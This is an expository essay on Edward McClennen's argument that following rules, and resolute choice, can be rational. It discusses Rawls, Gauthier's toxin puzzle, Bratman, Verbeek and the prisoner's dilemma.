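# Edward McClennen on why following rules can be rational

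## What is rule-guided choice, and why can it look irrational?

Edward McClennen was a philosopher who worked on rational choice theory, which studies how people ought to decide given their preferences and beliefs. In "Pragmatic Rationality and Rules" (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 1997), he argued that a person who cares only about consequences can have good reason to commit to a rule and keep to it without reconsidering each time it applies. The standard theory of rational choice seems to leave no room for this, since it is hard to see why someone who cares only about consequences should stop weighing them in each case.

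McClennen's 1997 article came in the middle of a long project. His book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) deals with decisions made in several steps and questions the foundations of the standard theory. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993) extends the discussion to political and economic institutions. After the 1997 article, he wrote a chapter called "The Rationality of Being Guided by Rules" for Mele and Rawling's *Oxford Handbook of Rationality* (2004). Throughout this work, McClennen uses an idea he called resolute choice, in which a person settles on the best plan and then carries it out unless new information arrives.

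People often act in line with a rule that plays no part in their thinking. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro gives an example in "How Rules Affect Practical Reasoning", a chapter of Verbeek's collection *Reasons and Intentions* (2008). Jim hates alcohol, so he never orders it in a bar. John is a recovering alcoholic who has committed himself never to drink again. Both men behave the same way in the bar, but only John has a rule against drinking, and he would mention it if somebody asked why he had ordered a Diet Coke. Jim doesn't need one, since he doesn't want to drink.

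John's choice is rule-guided in McClennen's sense. Piper (2013), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, gives the definition from page 211 of the 1997 article, which is that a rule guides people's behavior when they conform to it because the rule requires it. A commitment is the psychological disposition to follow the rule for that reason, so it is a fact about the person rather than an external constraint like a lock on the liquor cabinet. In the 2004 chapter, McClennen asks only whether it is rational for people to follow rules they have themselves accepted and perhaps helped to write.

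### Rawls's two concepts of rules

Many things people call rules could not serve as reasons in this way. "Take the highway at rush hour" is usually good advice, but nobody would cite it as a reason to take the highway when an accident has jammed it. McClennen used *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), by the political philosopher John Rawls, to separate rules of this kind from the ones that interested him.

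Rawls was defending utilitarianism, the view that right action produces the most good overall, against two old objections, one about punishment and one about promises. He did not claim that utilitarianism is ultimately correct. His reply to both objections is that critics confuse justifying a practice with justifying a particular act under it. He uses "practice" as a technical term for any activity that gets its structure from a system of rules defining its offices, moves, penalties and defenses, such as a game, a trial or a parliament.

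Rawls's first example is punishment. He imagines a son who asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son had asked why people put other people in jail, the father would have said that it protects good people from bad ones. The first answer refers to the past offense, as a judge's would, and the second refers to the future benefits of having the institution, as a legislator's would. So someone who thinks punishment must be based on guilt and someone who thinks it must do some good can both be right, if the first is talking about particular punishments and the second about the institution.

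This gives Rawls a reply to the moral philosopher E. F. Carritt, who had argued that a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if it deterred a wave of cruel crimes and everyone thought the man guilty. Rawls asks who is supposed to decide this, and with what authority. He thinks we can tell whether utilitarians must approve only by describing the institution that would permit it, which he calls "telishment". Its officials may stage the trial of an innocent man during a wave of similar offenses whenever they believe society will benefit. Nobody could keep a check on such officials. Citizens would never know whether a convict had committed a crime, and they would wonder whether they might be next. Rawls concludes that a utilitarian case for telishment is most unlikely. Because this is a judgment about how the institution would work in practice, it makes Carritt's conclusion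 much harder to reach but does not strictly rule it out.

The debate over promises is closer to McClennen's subject. Critics complained that a utilitarian would keep a promise only when keeping it did the most good. Utilitarians usually replied that every broken promise damages the valuable practice of promising, so keeping one's word nearly always does the most good. W. D. Ross, another moral philosopher, answered that one breach does the practice little harm and a secret breach does none. A son's promise to his dying father about the estate seems to bind him as much as any other, even if no one would ever know he had broken it.

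Rawls agrees that the usual defense fails, but he thinks both sides share a mistake. They assume that the person who promised is free to decide whether to keep the promise by adding up consequences. The point of promising is to give up that freedom, so that people can fix part of the future in advance and coordinate their plans. A practice in which "breaking it was best on the whole" is no excuse has obvious utilitarian advantages. Rawls says in a footnote that even for the deathbed promise, a reformer who thought about the practice would not want to allow that excuse, because then nobody could ask for or give a kind of promise that people often want.

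This doesn't make promises absolute. A promisor may still deliberate about whether a recognized excuse covers the case, and Rawls accepts that these excuses may include extremely severe consequences of keeping the promise. He also allows that every practice assumes a background of normal circumstances that nobody can spell out completely, and that a big enough change in them may release a person even where no stated exception applies. But the promisor may not weigh the case on its general merits. Rawls remarks that we would correct a child who tried to do so, because learning what a promise is includes learning that this excuse doesn't count.

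Rawls traces the critics' mistake to a view of rules that he calls the summary view. On this view, people decide many similar cases on their merits and then record the usual result as a rule to save time. His example is someone who decides that it would be better not to tell a dying patient the truth about an illness, meets similar cases, and forms a rule about them. The acts and circumstances can be described whether or not the rule exists. Anyone may reconsider a summary rule whenever a case looks unusual, and people who calculated quickly and without error would not need such rules.

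Practice rules work differently, because they create the acts they govern. Stealing a base or striking out is possible only in a game of baseball, although anyone can throw a ball or slide into a bag in an empty field. Rawls imagines a batter who asks for four strikes. We would assume he was asking what the rule was, and if he explained that he knew the rule but thought four strikes would be best on this occasion, the kindest response would be to take it as a joke. He can argue off the field that the game would be better with four strikes, but at the plate he cannot appeal to what would be best on the whole.

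Rawls says that some rules fit one description and some the other, with borderline cases between them, and he doubts that many rules of everyday morality belong to practices. His argument also leaves a gap that matters for McClennen. Rawls shows that the batter who wants a fourth strike has misunderstood his situation. But people who understand promising may still see that breaking a particular promise would benefit them, and it doesn't help to tell them that this is not an accepted excuse. McClennen raises a similar question at the start of his 2004 chapter. He notes that some people value following certain rules for its own sake, such as the dietary rules of a religion, and asks about rules that are worth having only for the benefits they produce.

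### Two forms of the puzzle

There is a simple argument that following rules of that kind makes no sense, which Shapiro put at the center of his doctoral dissertation, *Rules and Practical Reasoning* (1996). Suppose that a rule applies to what I am about to do. If the balance of reasons doesn't support doing what the rule requires, following the rule is irrational. If it does, I should perform the action for those reasons, and the rule adds nothing. (Shapiro's own solution is to treat adopting a rule as removing later options.) Mele and Rawling, in their summary of McClennen's chapter, present the same dilemma as the one he set out to resolve.

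Verbeek, introducing the 2008 collection, retells the real case of some nuns from Mother Teresa's order who wanted to open a homeless shelter in Manhattan. The city offered them two burned-out buildings for a dollar each. The building code required an elevator, the nuns' religious rule forbade them to use one, and the officials refused to waive the requirement. The nuns never appealed. Suppose they had, and the judge could see that everyone, including the city, would be better off without the elevator. A judge who still applied the code would be acting irrationally, according to the dilemma. Yet if judges set the law aside whenever that seems better, people can no longer predict what the courts will do, and the law no longer serves much of its purpose.

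Having the judge weigh predictability along with everything else repeats the old defense of promising and runs into a similar difficulty, since one ruling may do very little to make the law less predictable. Verbeek points out that the total may sometimes favor an exception even after the judge counts the remote effects on the rule of law, and no judge can be sure in advance that such cases will never come up. A judge who thinks this way cannot sincerely intend to apply the law in every case.

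Verbeek traces the apparent irrationality of rule-guided choice to an assumption that is almost an axiom in rational choice theory: a rational person considers only the options that still lie ahead. On this view, a past decision can change what those options are, but it isn't itself a reason to choose one of them. McClennen regarded this assumption as the theory's main defect.

The dilemma can arise for someone living alone. A second form of the puzzle needs other people, and McClennen states it in the 1993 paper. What benefits me about a shared rule is that others keep it. My own compliance is simply a cost. Some invented numbers make the structure clear. Ten people share a rule. Keeping it costs the keeper 3 units and gives each of the other nine people 1 unit. The possible results for any one of them are these:

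| What the others do | Result of keeping the rule | Result of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| All nine keep it | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 |
| Four keep it | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| None keep it | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, each person gains 3 by breaking the rule. But if all ten reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of the 6 they could have had. Someone who breaks the rule while the rest keep it is a free rider, and free riding looks rational.

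Much the same problem can arise between two people. In another of Verbeek's examples, a buyer without cash promises to send $100 tomorrow if the seller hands over a painting today. The seller is about to leave for somewhere far away, and the two will probably never meet again. Once the buyer has the painting, sending the money achieves nothing the buyer wants. A seller who foresees this will keep the painting, so a sale that both wanted falls through.

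McClennen connects the free-rider problem to Rawls. He concludes that people who reason in the standard way will treat even the rules of a practice as maxims, or summary rules, to follow when it suits them. They will also try to change the rules whenever that would serve their interests, even if it defeats the purpose of the practice. Society can respond with surveillance and penalties, but McClennen calls this second best. Enforcement secures only partial compliance, uses up resources, intrudes on privacy and, when officials have to apply the penalties, takes away people's freedom. A group whose members kept worthwhile rules voluntarily would get the benefits without these drawbacks.

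### What McClennen set out to show

Such a group would do better, but that does not show that any member has a reason to comply. McClennen wanted to supply that reason without adding anything to what people already care about. He starts from the principle, which Piper quotes from the 1990 book, that a choice is acceptable if and only if the agent most prefers its consequences. He calls this consequentialism. Piper prefers "utility-maximizing", to distinguish it from the moral theory of the same name, which is about what is good overall. Decision theory does not assume that rational people pursue only their own interests, and their preferences can be for anything.

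McClennen's argument does not rely on people having a taste for following rules. In the 1997 article (page 215, and note 44 on page 239), he mentions that some people may simply like acting under rules, or like being consistent with their earlier choices. For them, following a rule satisfies one more preference, so it would be easy to show that doing so can be rational. Piper thinks McClennen was right not to rely on this, since whether someone has such a taste is an accident of character. The argument would also not apply to people who lack the taste, and they are the ones who find the puzzle troubling.

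McClennen does not assume benevolence either, which separates his project from rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the rules that would do the most good overall. Piper explains that rule utilitarianism needs people who want to raise total or average well-being. McClennen asks only what is advantageous to one person at each relevant time, or mutually advantageous to several people who depend on one another's choices (page 216, note 13). A rule that makes one person much worse off and a thousand people slightly better off might pass the utilitarian test, but it is not mutually advantageous, so McClennen's argument gives the loser no reason to accept it.

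McClennen calls his position rule consequentialism (p. 258). At its center is a rational commitment to "extant" rules, meaning rules that people already have rather than an ideal code they might one day adopt. Piper adds that he never claimed that following rules is always beneficial. McClennen did not deny that a person might acquire the disposition to follow a rule through upbringing or biology. He wanted to show that, in some circumstances, a person could also acquire it by deliberating about consequences.

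## Why would one person keep to a plan after preferences change?

McClennen begins with one person, because someone's earlier and later selves can get in each other's way much as two people can. His example in the 1997 article is a dieter who makes a resolution in the morning and breaks it at dinner. Piper gives numbers for a dieter called Irene, who could also ask a dentist to wire her jaw shut:

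| | Stick to the diet | Have the jaw wired | Abandon the diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene in the morning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene at dinner | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The argument uses only the order of the numbers within each row, so a 5 in the morning doesn't have to be worth the same as a 5 at dinner. Irene learns nothing new during the day, and she knows in the morning what she will want in the evening.

The economist Robert Strotz began the formal study of such cases in the 1950s, using the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. McClennen points out that the story can mean either that the Sirens overpower Ulysses' will, as an addictive drug might, or that Ulysses simply comes to prefer something else when he hears them. McClennen's argument is only about people whose preferences change.

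### Four ways of choosing

A myopic Irene adopts the diet because she likes that plan best, and doesn't ask whether she will still want to follow it at dinner. She then prefers to eat, so she eats. This outcome is a 1 in her morning ranking, and she has wasted the diet food she bought. People who plan far ahead can also be myopic in this sense. McClennen mentions someone who saves for Christmas presents but doesn't allow for her later wish to spend the money on something else.

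A sophisticated Irene predicts that she would break the diet, so she rules out keeping to it. Her remaining options are having her jaw wired, worth 4, and abandoning the diet, worth 1, so she calls the dentist. If neither wiring nor any other device were available, she wouldn't start the diet, which would save her the price of the food.

Calling the dentist is precommitment because Irene gives something up to set an outside constraint that removes a later option. McClennen counts this as a form of sophisticated choice, but he objects to the burdens it imposes. On page 234 of the 1997 article, which Piper quotes, he lists the fees for a diet club, the effort of keeping the wrong food out of reach and the risk of friends' disapproval. Irene cares about these things both in the morning and at dinner, so they count as losses at both times. The 1993 paper adds that people who precommit lose freedom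 because they no longer make the later choice themselves, and lose flexibility because they may be unable to undo the arrangement if it turns out badly. For example, Ulysses can do little about a mutiny while he is tied to the mast.

A resolute Irene adopts the diet and then keeps to it. McClennen describes this as the reverse of sophisticated choice (p. 231), because she fits her later choice to her plan rather than fitting her plan to the later choice she predicts. She ends up with 5 in the morning and 3 at dinner, instead of the 4 and 1 that wiring would have given her. Her morning and dinner selves both prefer this outcome, so it is Pareto-better.

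The argument depends on the comparison with wiring. Sticking to the diet is not Pareto-better than abandoning it, since Irene at dinner would most like to abandon it. McClennen accepts that a resolute person might just be tyrannizing over her later selves, and he defends resoluteness only where the selves are cooperating. Piper describes another dieter, Myron, who expects to give in at dinner but can't bring himself to have his jaw wired. If he isn't resolute, he will simply abandon the diet, and his later self would like that best. McClennen's argument therefore gives Myron at dinner no reason to keep to the diet, even though he made the same resolution as Irene. (Piper thinks he has a reason of another kind.)

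### Separability

The sophisticated Irene rules out the diet because she assumes that she will judge dinner afresh when it comes. The principle behind this is separability, which McClennen defines in the 1993 paper. It requires a person who reaches any later point in a plan to choose whatever she would choose in a new decision problem with the same remaining choices and outcomes but no history. If a woman with Irene's dinner preferences sat down to the same meal without having planned anything, she would eat, so according to separability Irene must eat too.

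McClennen shows that caring only about consequences does not by itself commit someone to this conclusion. Irene preferred one outcome in the morning and prefers another at dinner, so the principle that people should choose by their preferences for consequences does not settle what she should do. To conclude that she should eat, we also need separability, which makes only her present preferences among the outcomes still available count. A planner who accepts both principles can work backward from the last choice, working out what she would do at each choice before evaluating the one that precedes it. If she also adopts only plans that she expects to carry out, she has to reject the diet. McClennen keeps the principle about consequences and gives up separability, at least for problems like Irene's.

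His 1993 paper considers three defenses of separability, one of which comes from the theory of action. According to this defense, a preference Irene had this morning can't directly cause what she does at dinner, so her action must be explained by a preference she has at dinner. McClennen replies that this does little to support separability, since at dinner she may prefer to do what she earlier intended. That preference need not be a mere taste for consistency, because treating plans as binding gets her more of what she wants at both times.

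Another defense of separability, which McClennen associates with the economist Peter Hammond, is that consistency requires it. If Irene would eat when facing these options for the first time, it seems inconsistent for her to refuse because of something that happened earlier. McClennen asks why the two choices must match. Some theorists appeal to intuition, but he observes that after forty years of debate many people have the opposite intuition. If both sides have only intuition to rely on, neither can expect the other to give way.

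The remaining defense of separability is that people who reject it might suffer for it, as myopic choosers do. Decision theorists often criticize myopic choosers by describing a series of trades or bets that such a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. McClennen answers that in cases like Irene's, the loss comes from accepting separability. Only her own disposition to reconsider keeps the sophisticated Irene from an outcome that both her selves prefer to wiring. If rationality required separability, a fully rational person would end up with less money, freedom and flexibility than someone with the right sort of irrationality. McClennen adds that theorists recommend sophisticated choice over myopic choice because it does better, and he thinks they should prefer resolute choice to sophisticated choice for the same reason.

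McClennen does not conclude that people should always stick to their plans. If Irene learned at dinner that the diet was harming her, she could drop it. The case for being resolute is also weaker for people who doubt that they can choose rationally. McClennen regards weakness of will as a sign of imperfect rationality, and he thinks advice about precommitment is best addressed to people who are not fully rational. Someone who knows from experience that her resolutions fail may still do well to call the dentist.

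### Why should the avoided wiring count at dinner?

Suppose Irene has resolved to diet, has left her jaw alone, and is now looking at the menu. Breaking the diet is worth 5 to her and keeping it is worth 3. The outcome worth 1 is no longer possible because she avoided it this morning, so it is hard to see why she should take it into account.

McClennen answers that Irene should treat dinner as part of a plan already under way, not as the start of a problem. In passages from the 1990 book that Piper quotes, he says that a resolute person compares all the prospects that were open at the outset and sees each later choice as a point at which to continue the plan. He argues in the 1997 article (p. 241) that such a plan is defensible both when she makes it and when she carries it out, because it saves resources that she values at both times. If Irene were someone who would break the diet, she would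 have foreseen this in the morning and called the dentist. Her jaw is free at dinner because she expected to keep her resolution.

This explains why Irene should want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives her a reason to refuse the food, since her jaw will stay free even if she eats. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief may help her keep to the diet. They may, but an opponent could agree that Irene feels grateful and still ask why she should act on the feeling. McClennen needs the argument to work for a single dinner, because if Irene faced the same temptation every evening, even a sophisticated chooser would take into account that breaking the diet tonight might lead her to call the dentist tomorrow.

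David Gauthier defended a similar view, as McClennen noted. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) says that a rational person can keep a commitment if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never made one. He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By eight you will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. Gauthier says you should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. He remarks that you would gladly spend the night tied to a couch with a tube in your mouth if that would convince the donor, but deciding to drink gets you the same money without the bad night.

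Gauthier's opponent can accept all this and still call drinking irrational. On that view, it would be rational to turn yourself into someone who drinks, even though this means making yourself usefully irrational. Gauthier accepts that this position is formally consistent, but he objects that the opponent's kind of reasoning defeats its own aim when another account of rationality does not. He thinks we should assess a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the actions it makes possible, such as forming the intention that wins the money. We should then assess an action by whether that way of deliberating supports it.

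Gauthier's test would have Irene keep to the diet if the alternative to resolving was wiring, since at dinner she gives sticking to it a 3 and wiring only a 1. But Irene's preferences change, while in the toxin case they stay the same throughout. Gauthier's argument assumes a single aim, that one's life go as well as possible, and he concedes that reasons and aims don't always fit together because people's perspectives change over time.

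The test is also stricter than asking whether the commitment was reasonable when made. Gauthier once defended keeping any commitment that passed that weaker test, but he gave up the view because of threats. If I threaten to stop maintaining a lane I share with my neighbor, and the threat fails, carrying it out leaves me worse off than if I had said nothing. He now thinks I should carry it out only if it belongs to a general policy of making and enforcing threats that has left me better off overall.

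### Bratman on temptation and the toxin

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives prior plans considerable weight but would not drink the toxin. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he explains that people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate their activities, so they generally do well to leave settled plans alone. Suppose I arrive at the theater and find that the tickets cost more than I expected. If I stopped to think, I might decide to go to a concert instead, but it can still be reasonable to go in, because I am following a habit of leaving plans alone that serves me well over time.

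McClennen used this view against Bratman in the 1990 book. Bratman considers certain habits reasonable partly because they help people coordinate with their future selves. McClennen argued that the toxin puzzle is a coordination problem of this kind, so a habit that leads you to drink the toxin should also count as reasonable. Bratman agrees that coordination matters but limits when a habit can justify keeping to a plan. In his view, if a person would obviously do better to abandon the plan, even given the drawbacks of reconsidering, they have to reconsider unless they have a special reason to distrust their judgment. Carrying on because the habit is generally useful would be a version of what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship". Bratman conjectures that a designer of an artificial planning system could build in McClennen's policy without this problem, since the designer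 would only be choosing a policy and would not have to justify each act under it.

Irene knows that she prefers eating to dieting, so this restriction seems to count against her resolution. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, treats temptation differently, using the example of someone who wants to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. When the second glass arrives, they think it would be better to have it, just this once. Bratman gives two reasons why it may be rational to refuse. A general policy helps organize a person's life over time, while the ranking in favor of a second glass concerns only this evening, so the policy better represents where the person stands. The drinker also knows that they would later regret the second glass and would be glad to have refused it. Bratman thinks that without something like this expected regret,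 a present ranking would normally override an earlier policy.

Such regret is familiar. Morris and Ripstein note in *Practical Reason and Preference* that people can regret breaking a commitment even when they don't doubt that breaking it best served their ends at the time. Regret also distinguishes the wine case from the toxin case. Someone who has received the million dollars and poured the toxin away has nothing obvious to regret the next day, so regret gives them no reason to drink it.

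Whether Bratman would side with the resolute Irene depends on how she will feel the next morning, which Piper's numbers don't include. If she will wish she had kept to the diet, he and McClennen can agree. If her preferences have changed for good, she may never regret eating, and this reason to refuse no longer applies. McClennen's reason would remain, because she would still have avoided the dentist. I find Bratman's account more convincing at the dinner table, because it appeals to a possible regret that is still ahead of Irene.

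In the blog post *Rational Powers in Action II*, Sergio Tenenbaum questions an assumption behind much of this debate. He objects to theories that assess rationality one moment at a time, even if they let earlier attitudes count. Whether someone wrote a book rationally over ten years depends on what they did during the whole period, and isn't settled by whether each moment was rational. A long diet is plausibly similar, since one dessert rarely ruins it. Irene's problem is harder because everything depends on one dinner.

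### Does doing better make a way of choosing rational?

McClennen and Gauthier both argue that their way of choosing is rational because people who use it do better. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice* (2007), rejects this test. He borrows McClennen's term "pragmatic foundationalism" for the view that success is both necessary and sufficient to show that a way of choosing is rational. A gamble shows why actual success can't be the standard. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $100 is worth $10 on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings should prefer it to a certain $1. She will get nothing nine times out of ten, but that doesn't make her choice irrational. Verbeek argues that success is the wrong test even when chance plays no part.

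Verbeek draws on an objection by the philosopher David Velleman. If we choose a way of choosing because it benefits us, we are already using a standard of rational choice, which is what we wanted to justify. Velleman thinks we discover the correct standard, as we discover whether a belief is true. In the toxin puzzle, believing that resoluteness is rational would help you win a million dollars, but the belief could still be false. Verbeek does not think this objection is decisive by itself, since a pragmatist would deny that accepting a standard of choice is a matter of truth.

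Gauthier and Verbeek disagree about whether action resembles belief. Gauthier says it doesn't, because a person can see that her life would go better if she held a badly supported belief, but she can't see, at the moment of acting, that it would go better if she did something her best methods for achieving success don't support. Verbeek replies that Gauthier should have compared success in action with truth in belief, where the same limit applies. Galileo might have reached a truth by ignoring the evidence, but he couldn't have known this at the time without grounds that a sound method would accept. Verbeek concludes that a good way of choosing can fail, just as a sound method of inquiry can lead to a false belief. He still thinks people should not use a way of choosing that they have reason to believe will fail.

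His other criticism is that what counts as doing better may be unclear when preferences shift. He imagines someone choosing among three lotteries without any idea how likely the events E1, E2 and E3 are. She wants to keep her largest possible regret small, where regret is the gap between what she wins and the most she could have won in the same event.

| Lottery | E1 | E2 | E3 | Largest regret with A, B and C available | Largest regret with only A and C available |
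|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | not available |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

Suppose someone prefers A when A, B and C are all available, but to get A she must first turn down B and then choose between A and C. Once B is gone, she prefers C, although her attitude to regret hasn't changed. If she is a resolute chooser, she will still take A, but we can't call that a success unless we already know that her first ranking matters more than her second.

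Verbeek acknowledges that McClennen claims an advantage for resolute choice only when the earlier and later selves agree about what is best. Irene's selves both prefer dieting to wiring, but they disagree about whether dieting is better than eating. Her case therefore supports resoluteness over precommitment more clearly than it shows that she must refuse the food.

In *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008), Wlodek Rabinowicz draws a more limited conclusion from the bets and trades with guaranteed losses that philosophers use to defend rules for beliefs and preferences. He argues that a competent reasoner who breaks such a rule will suffer the loss only if she makes her decisions separately instead of together. Deciding things together is fairly easy at a single time but can be burdensome when the decisions are spread over months or years. The arguments therefore show that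 people who want to be able to decide things separately had better follow the rules, but not that breaking the rules is irrational in itself. The philosopher Isaac Levi holds that such arguments are valid unconditionally when all the choices occur at one time, and have no force when the choices are spread over time.

Both conclusions bear on resolute choice, though neither is directly about it. On Levi's view, Irene's loss from wiring would not show that separability is mistaken, because the loss arises from choices made at different times. On Rabinowicz's approach, McClennen could say only that Irene has a reason to be resolute if she wants to avoid the costs of precommitment and can treat the morning and the evening as one decision.

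## Does the argument carry over to rules shared by many people?

McClennen thought the argument carried over to shared rules. Irene has to cooperate only with her own later self, but someone who keeps a shared rule depends on other people, who may do better by breaking it. Piper says the 1997 article deals with both kinds of case, but Piper discusses only the one-person argument. We therefore can't tell from Piper's account whether the article keeps, changes or drops the steps McClennen used to extend the argument to groups in the 1993 paper. Those steps start with a two-player game.

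### A game in which one player is tempted

The game takes place under what McClennen calls ideal conditions. Both players are fully rational, and they have common knowledge of this, of the possible moves and of each other's preferences. Each player knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. McClennen adds that there are no hidden reasons, because each player can anticipate any conclusion the other will reach.

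A moves first and can opt out or begin cooperating. If she begins cooperating, B can cooperate too or protect himself, and A then makes the final choice. Players prefer results with higher numbers.

| A's first move | B's response | A's final move | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out | none | none | 3 | 3 |
| Begin cooperating | Respond in kind | Keep cooperating | 4 | 4 |
| Begin cooperating | Respond in kind | Exploit B | 5 | 1 |
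| Begin cooperating | Protect himself | Protect herself too | 2 | 2 |
| Begin cooperating | Protect himself | Cooperate anyway | 1 | 5 |

Standard theory solves the game by reasoning backward from the last move. If B has responded in kind, A exploits him to get 5 instead of 4, and he gets 1. If B has protected himself, A protects herself to get 2 instead of 1, and he gets 2. B foresees both results and protects himself. A foresees this, so she expects 2 if she begins to cooperate and 3 if she opts out. She opts out, and they get 3 each when they could have had 4.

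B would cooperate too, and get 4 instead of 2, if he were sure that A would keep cooperating. McClennen says that A's conflict is with herself, or perhaps with her future self. He also suggests reading the opt-out as a kind of precommitment, in which A pays a third party to guarantee her final move and the fee leaves both players worse off. A is then like Irene calling the dentist. If Irene need not treat dinner as a fresh decision, A need not treat her last move as one either. She can start cooperating and continue, and B, who knows this about her, can safely cooperate too.

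Irene's preferences change but A's do not, a difference between the two cases that McClennen passes over. A's first choice throughout is to get 5 and leave B with 1, so neither her earlier nor her later self objects to exploiting him. This makes her case more like the toxin puzzle than like Irene's. Under Gauthier's test, she should still keep cooperating, since 4 is better than the 3 she would have had without committing herself, but anyone who would pour the toxin away will probably want to exploit B.

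McClennen next has the players choose complete plans at the same time. B's best reply to a cooperative plan is still to cooperate, so A can't blame his caution for the poor result. But to cooperate, A now has to reject a plan that is never worse for her and sometimes better. If she plans to exploit B, she gets 5 instead of 4 when he cooperates and the same 2 when he doesn't.

### The prisoner's dilemma

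In the prisoner's dilemma, both players face this temptation, and they face it whatever the other one does. Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, tells the story with two men called Butch and Sundance, whom the police suspect of robbing a bank. If both keep silent, each serves two years for a lesser crime. If both confess, each serves ten. If only one confesses, he serves one year and the other serves thirty. Each man shortens his own sentence by confessing, whether or not his partner does, so both confess and serve ten years. McClennen's version has this form, with A's result first:

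| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting dominates cooperating, meaning that a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. An earlier promise doesn't change this. Haji points out that if Butch and Sundance had agreed before the robbery to keep silent, each could still do better by confessing while the other kept his word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that people with unselfish goals can face the same problem.

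McClennen thinks the case for defecting relies on a second form of separability. It requires a player to rank her options in the game exactly as she would if the other player were replaced by a natural event, such as the weather, with the same probabilities. If A thinks B is 90 percent likely to cooperate, and the payoffs measure how much she values each result, then cooperating is worth 3.7 to her on average and defecting is worth 4.7. She would choose the option worth 4.7 if the result depended on the weather, so separability requires her to defect against B. Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating however likely she thinks B is to cooperate.

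McClennen rejects this principle for ideal games because players who follow it do worse than players who don't over a wide range of games. He argues that a player in the prisoner's dilemma lacks assurance only because she expects the other player to defect if she cooperates, and that she expects this only because she assumes that rational players accept separability. Once we drop that assumption, he says, mutual cooperation is clearly the rational solution.

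The step from the first game to the prisoner's dilemma is larger than McClennen suggests. In the first game, B can keep reasoning in the standard way, because his best reply to cooperation is to cooperate. He only needs assurance that A will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help in the same way, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate can get 5 by defecting. To cooperate, both players have to turn down that better result. McClennen accepts in a footnote that his theory must give up dominance reasoning.

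A standard game theorist would see that as a good reason to reject the theory. B's choice doesn't depend on A's, and whichever choice he makes, A gets 1 more by defecting. She would like to choose between 4 for both and 2 for both, but neither player can make that choice alone. One possible reply is that two perfectly rational players will reason alike, so if A cooperates, B will too. The game theorist Ken Binmore attributes an argument of this kind to Anatol Rapoport and calls it the "Symmetry Fallacy".

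Allan Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) shows how such reasoning can go wrong. Suppose you have won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. You are good at arithmetic, so if you are going to mark $130, the total is $130. But that would be a silly reason to mark $130, because your answer is evidence of the total and doesn't affect it. Gibbard was replying to another of McClennen's papers on ideal games and doesn't discuss the prisoner's dilemma, but his point applies there too. A's cooperation may be excellent evidence that B will cooperate, but it doesn't follow that if A were to defect, B would have defected too.

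Gibbard also denies that playing against a rational person is fundamentally different from playing against nature, and McClennen's argument depends on that difference. Gibbard imagines a gene that makes smoking cause cancer in its carriers and also makes them reckless enough to smoke, so choosing to smoke is a sign that you have the gene. Some of the oddities McClennen finds in games also appear here, although you have no opponent. Gibbard thinks they arise when a choice gives evidence about something it can't affect.

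McClennen has a reply that doesn't require A to influence B. Gibbard notes that he and McClennen agree that it is a mistake to choose as if the other player could see your move and respond to it. Two drivers heading toward each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, would both drive straight on if they reasoned that way. McClennen argues instead that a theory of rationality must recommend the same choice to both players, because they are in the same position and neither has hidden reasons. A can get 5 only if B cooperates while she defects, so two players who follow the same theory will never reach that result. They will get 4 each if the theory recommends cooperation and 2 each if it recommends defection, and only their acceptance of the second theory keeps them from getting 4. McClennen adds that economists already expect rational traders in a perfectly competitive market to use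 every opportunity for mutual gain. If his opponents object that dominance stops the players from doing the same, he can reply that dominance is the principle in dispute, so they can't simply assume it.

The reply shows that A and B would both be better off if both accepted McClennen's theory. It gives A less reason to follow the theory when she is confident that B will, because she could then get 5 by not cooperating. In the first game, her own steadiness raised her result from 3 to 4, but here, if B's choice is fixed, cooperating lowers her result by 1. She benefits from being a cooperator if B will cooperate only with people he can recognize as cooperators. That gives her a reason to have the disposition, but Irene's dinner showed how hard it is to derive a reason for the act from a reason for the disposition. Haji rejected an earlier defense of cooperation by McClennen, concluding that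 people may sometimes have to act either immorally or irrationally.

When the game is repeated and both players know which round is the last, the standard analysis is that they will defect in that round. They then have nothing to gain by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. McClennen rejects the first step because he considers it rational to cooperate even in the last round. When the game has no known end, game theorists already accept that threats of punishment can make cooperation rational. McClennen objects that their results depend on complicated assumptions about which threats are credible, and that these results also allow almost any other outcome.

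### Free riding in larger groups

The ten people who each give up 3 units to follow a shared rule are in a ten-person prisoner's dilemma. McClennen asks how a theory of rationality could determine who should free ride. The theory can't prescribe that all ten break the rule, because free riding is beneficial only if others cooperate. It also has no basis for prescribing that one person break the rule and nine keep it, because all ten are alike.

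A standard theorist, however, doesn't have to pick anyone out. On the standard view all ten should break the rule, so nobody has anyone to exploit. McClennen's question is a problem for people who think that cooperating is rational for most of the group and free riding is rational for a few, but it doesn't show that cooperating is rational.

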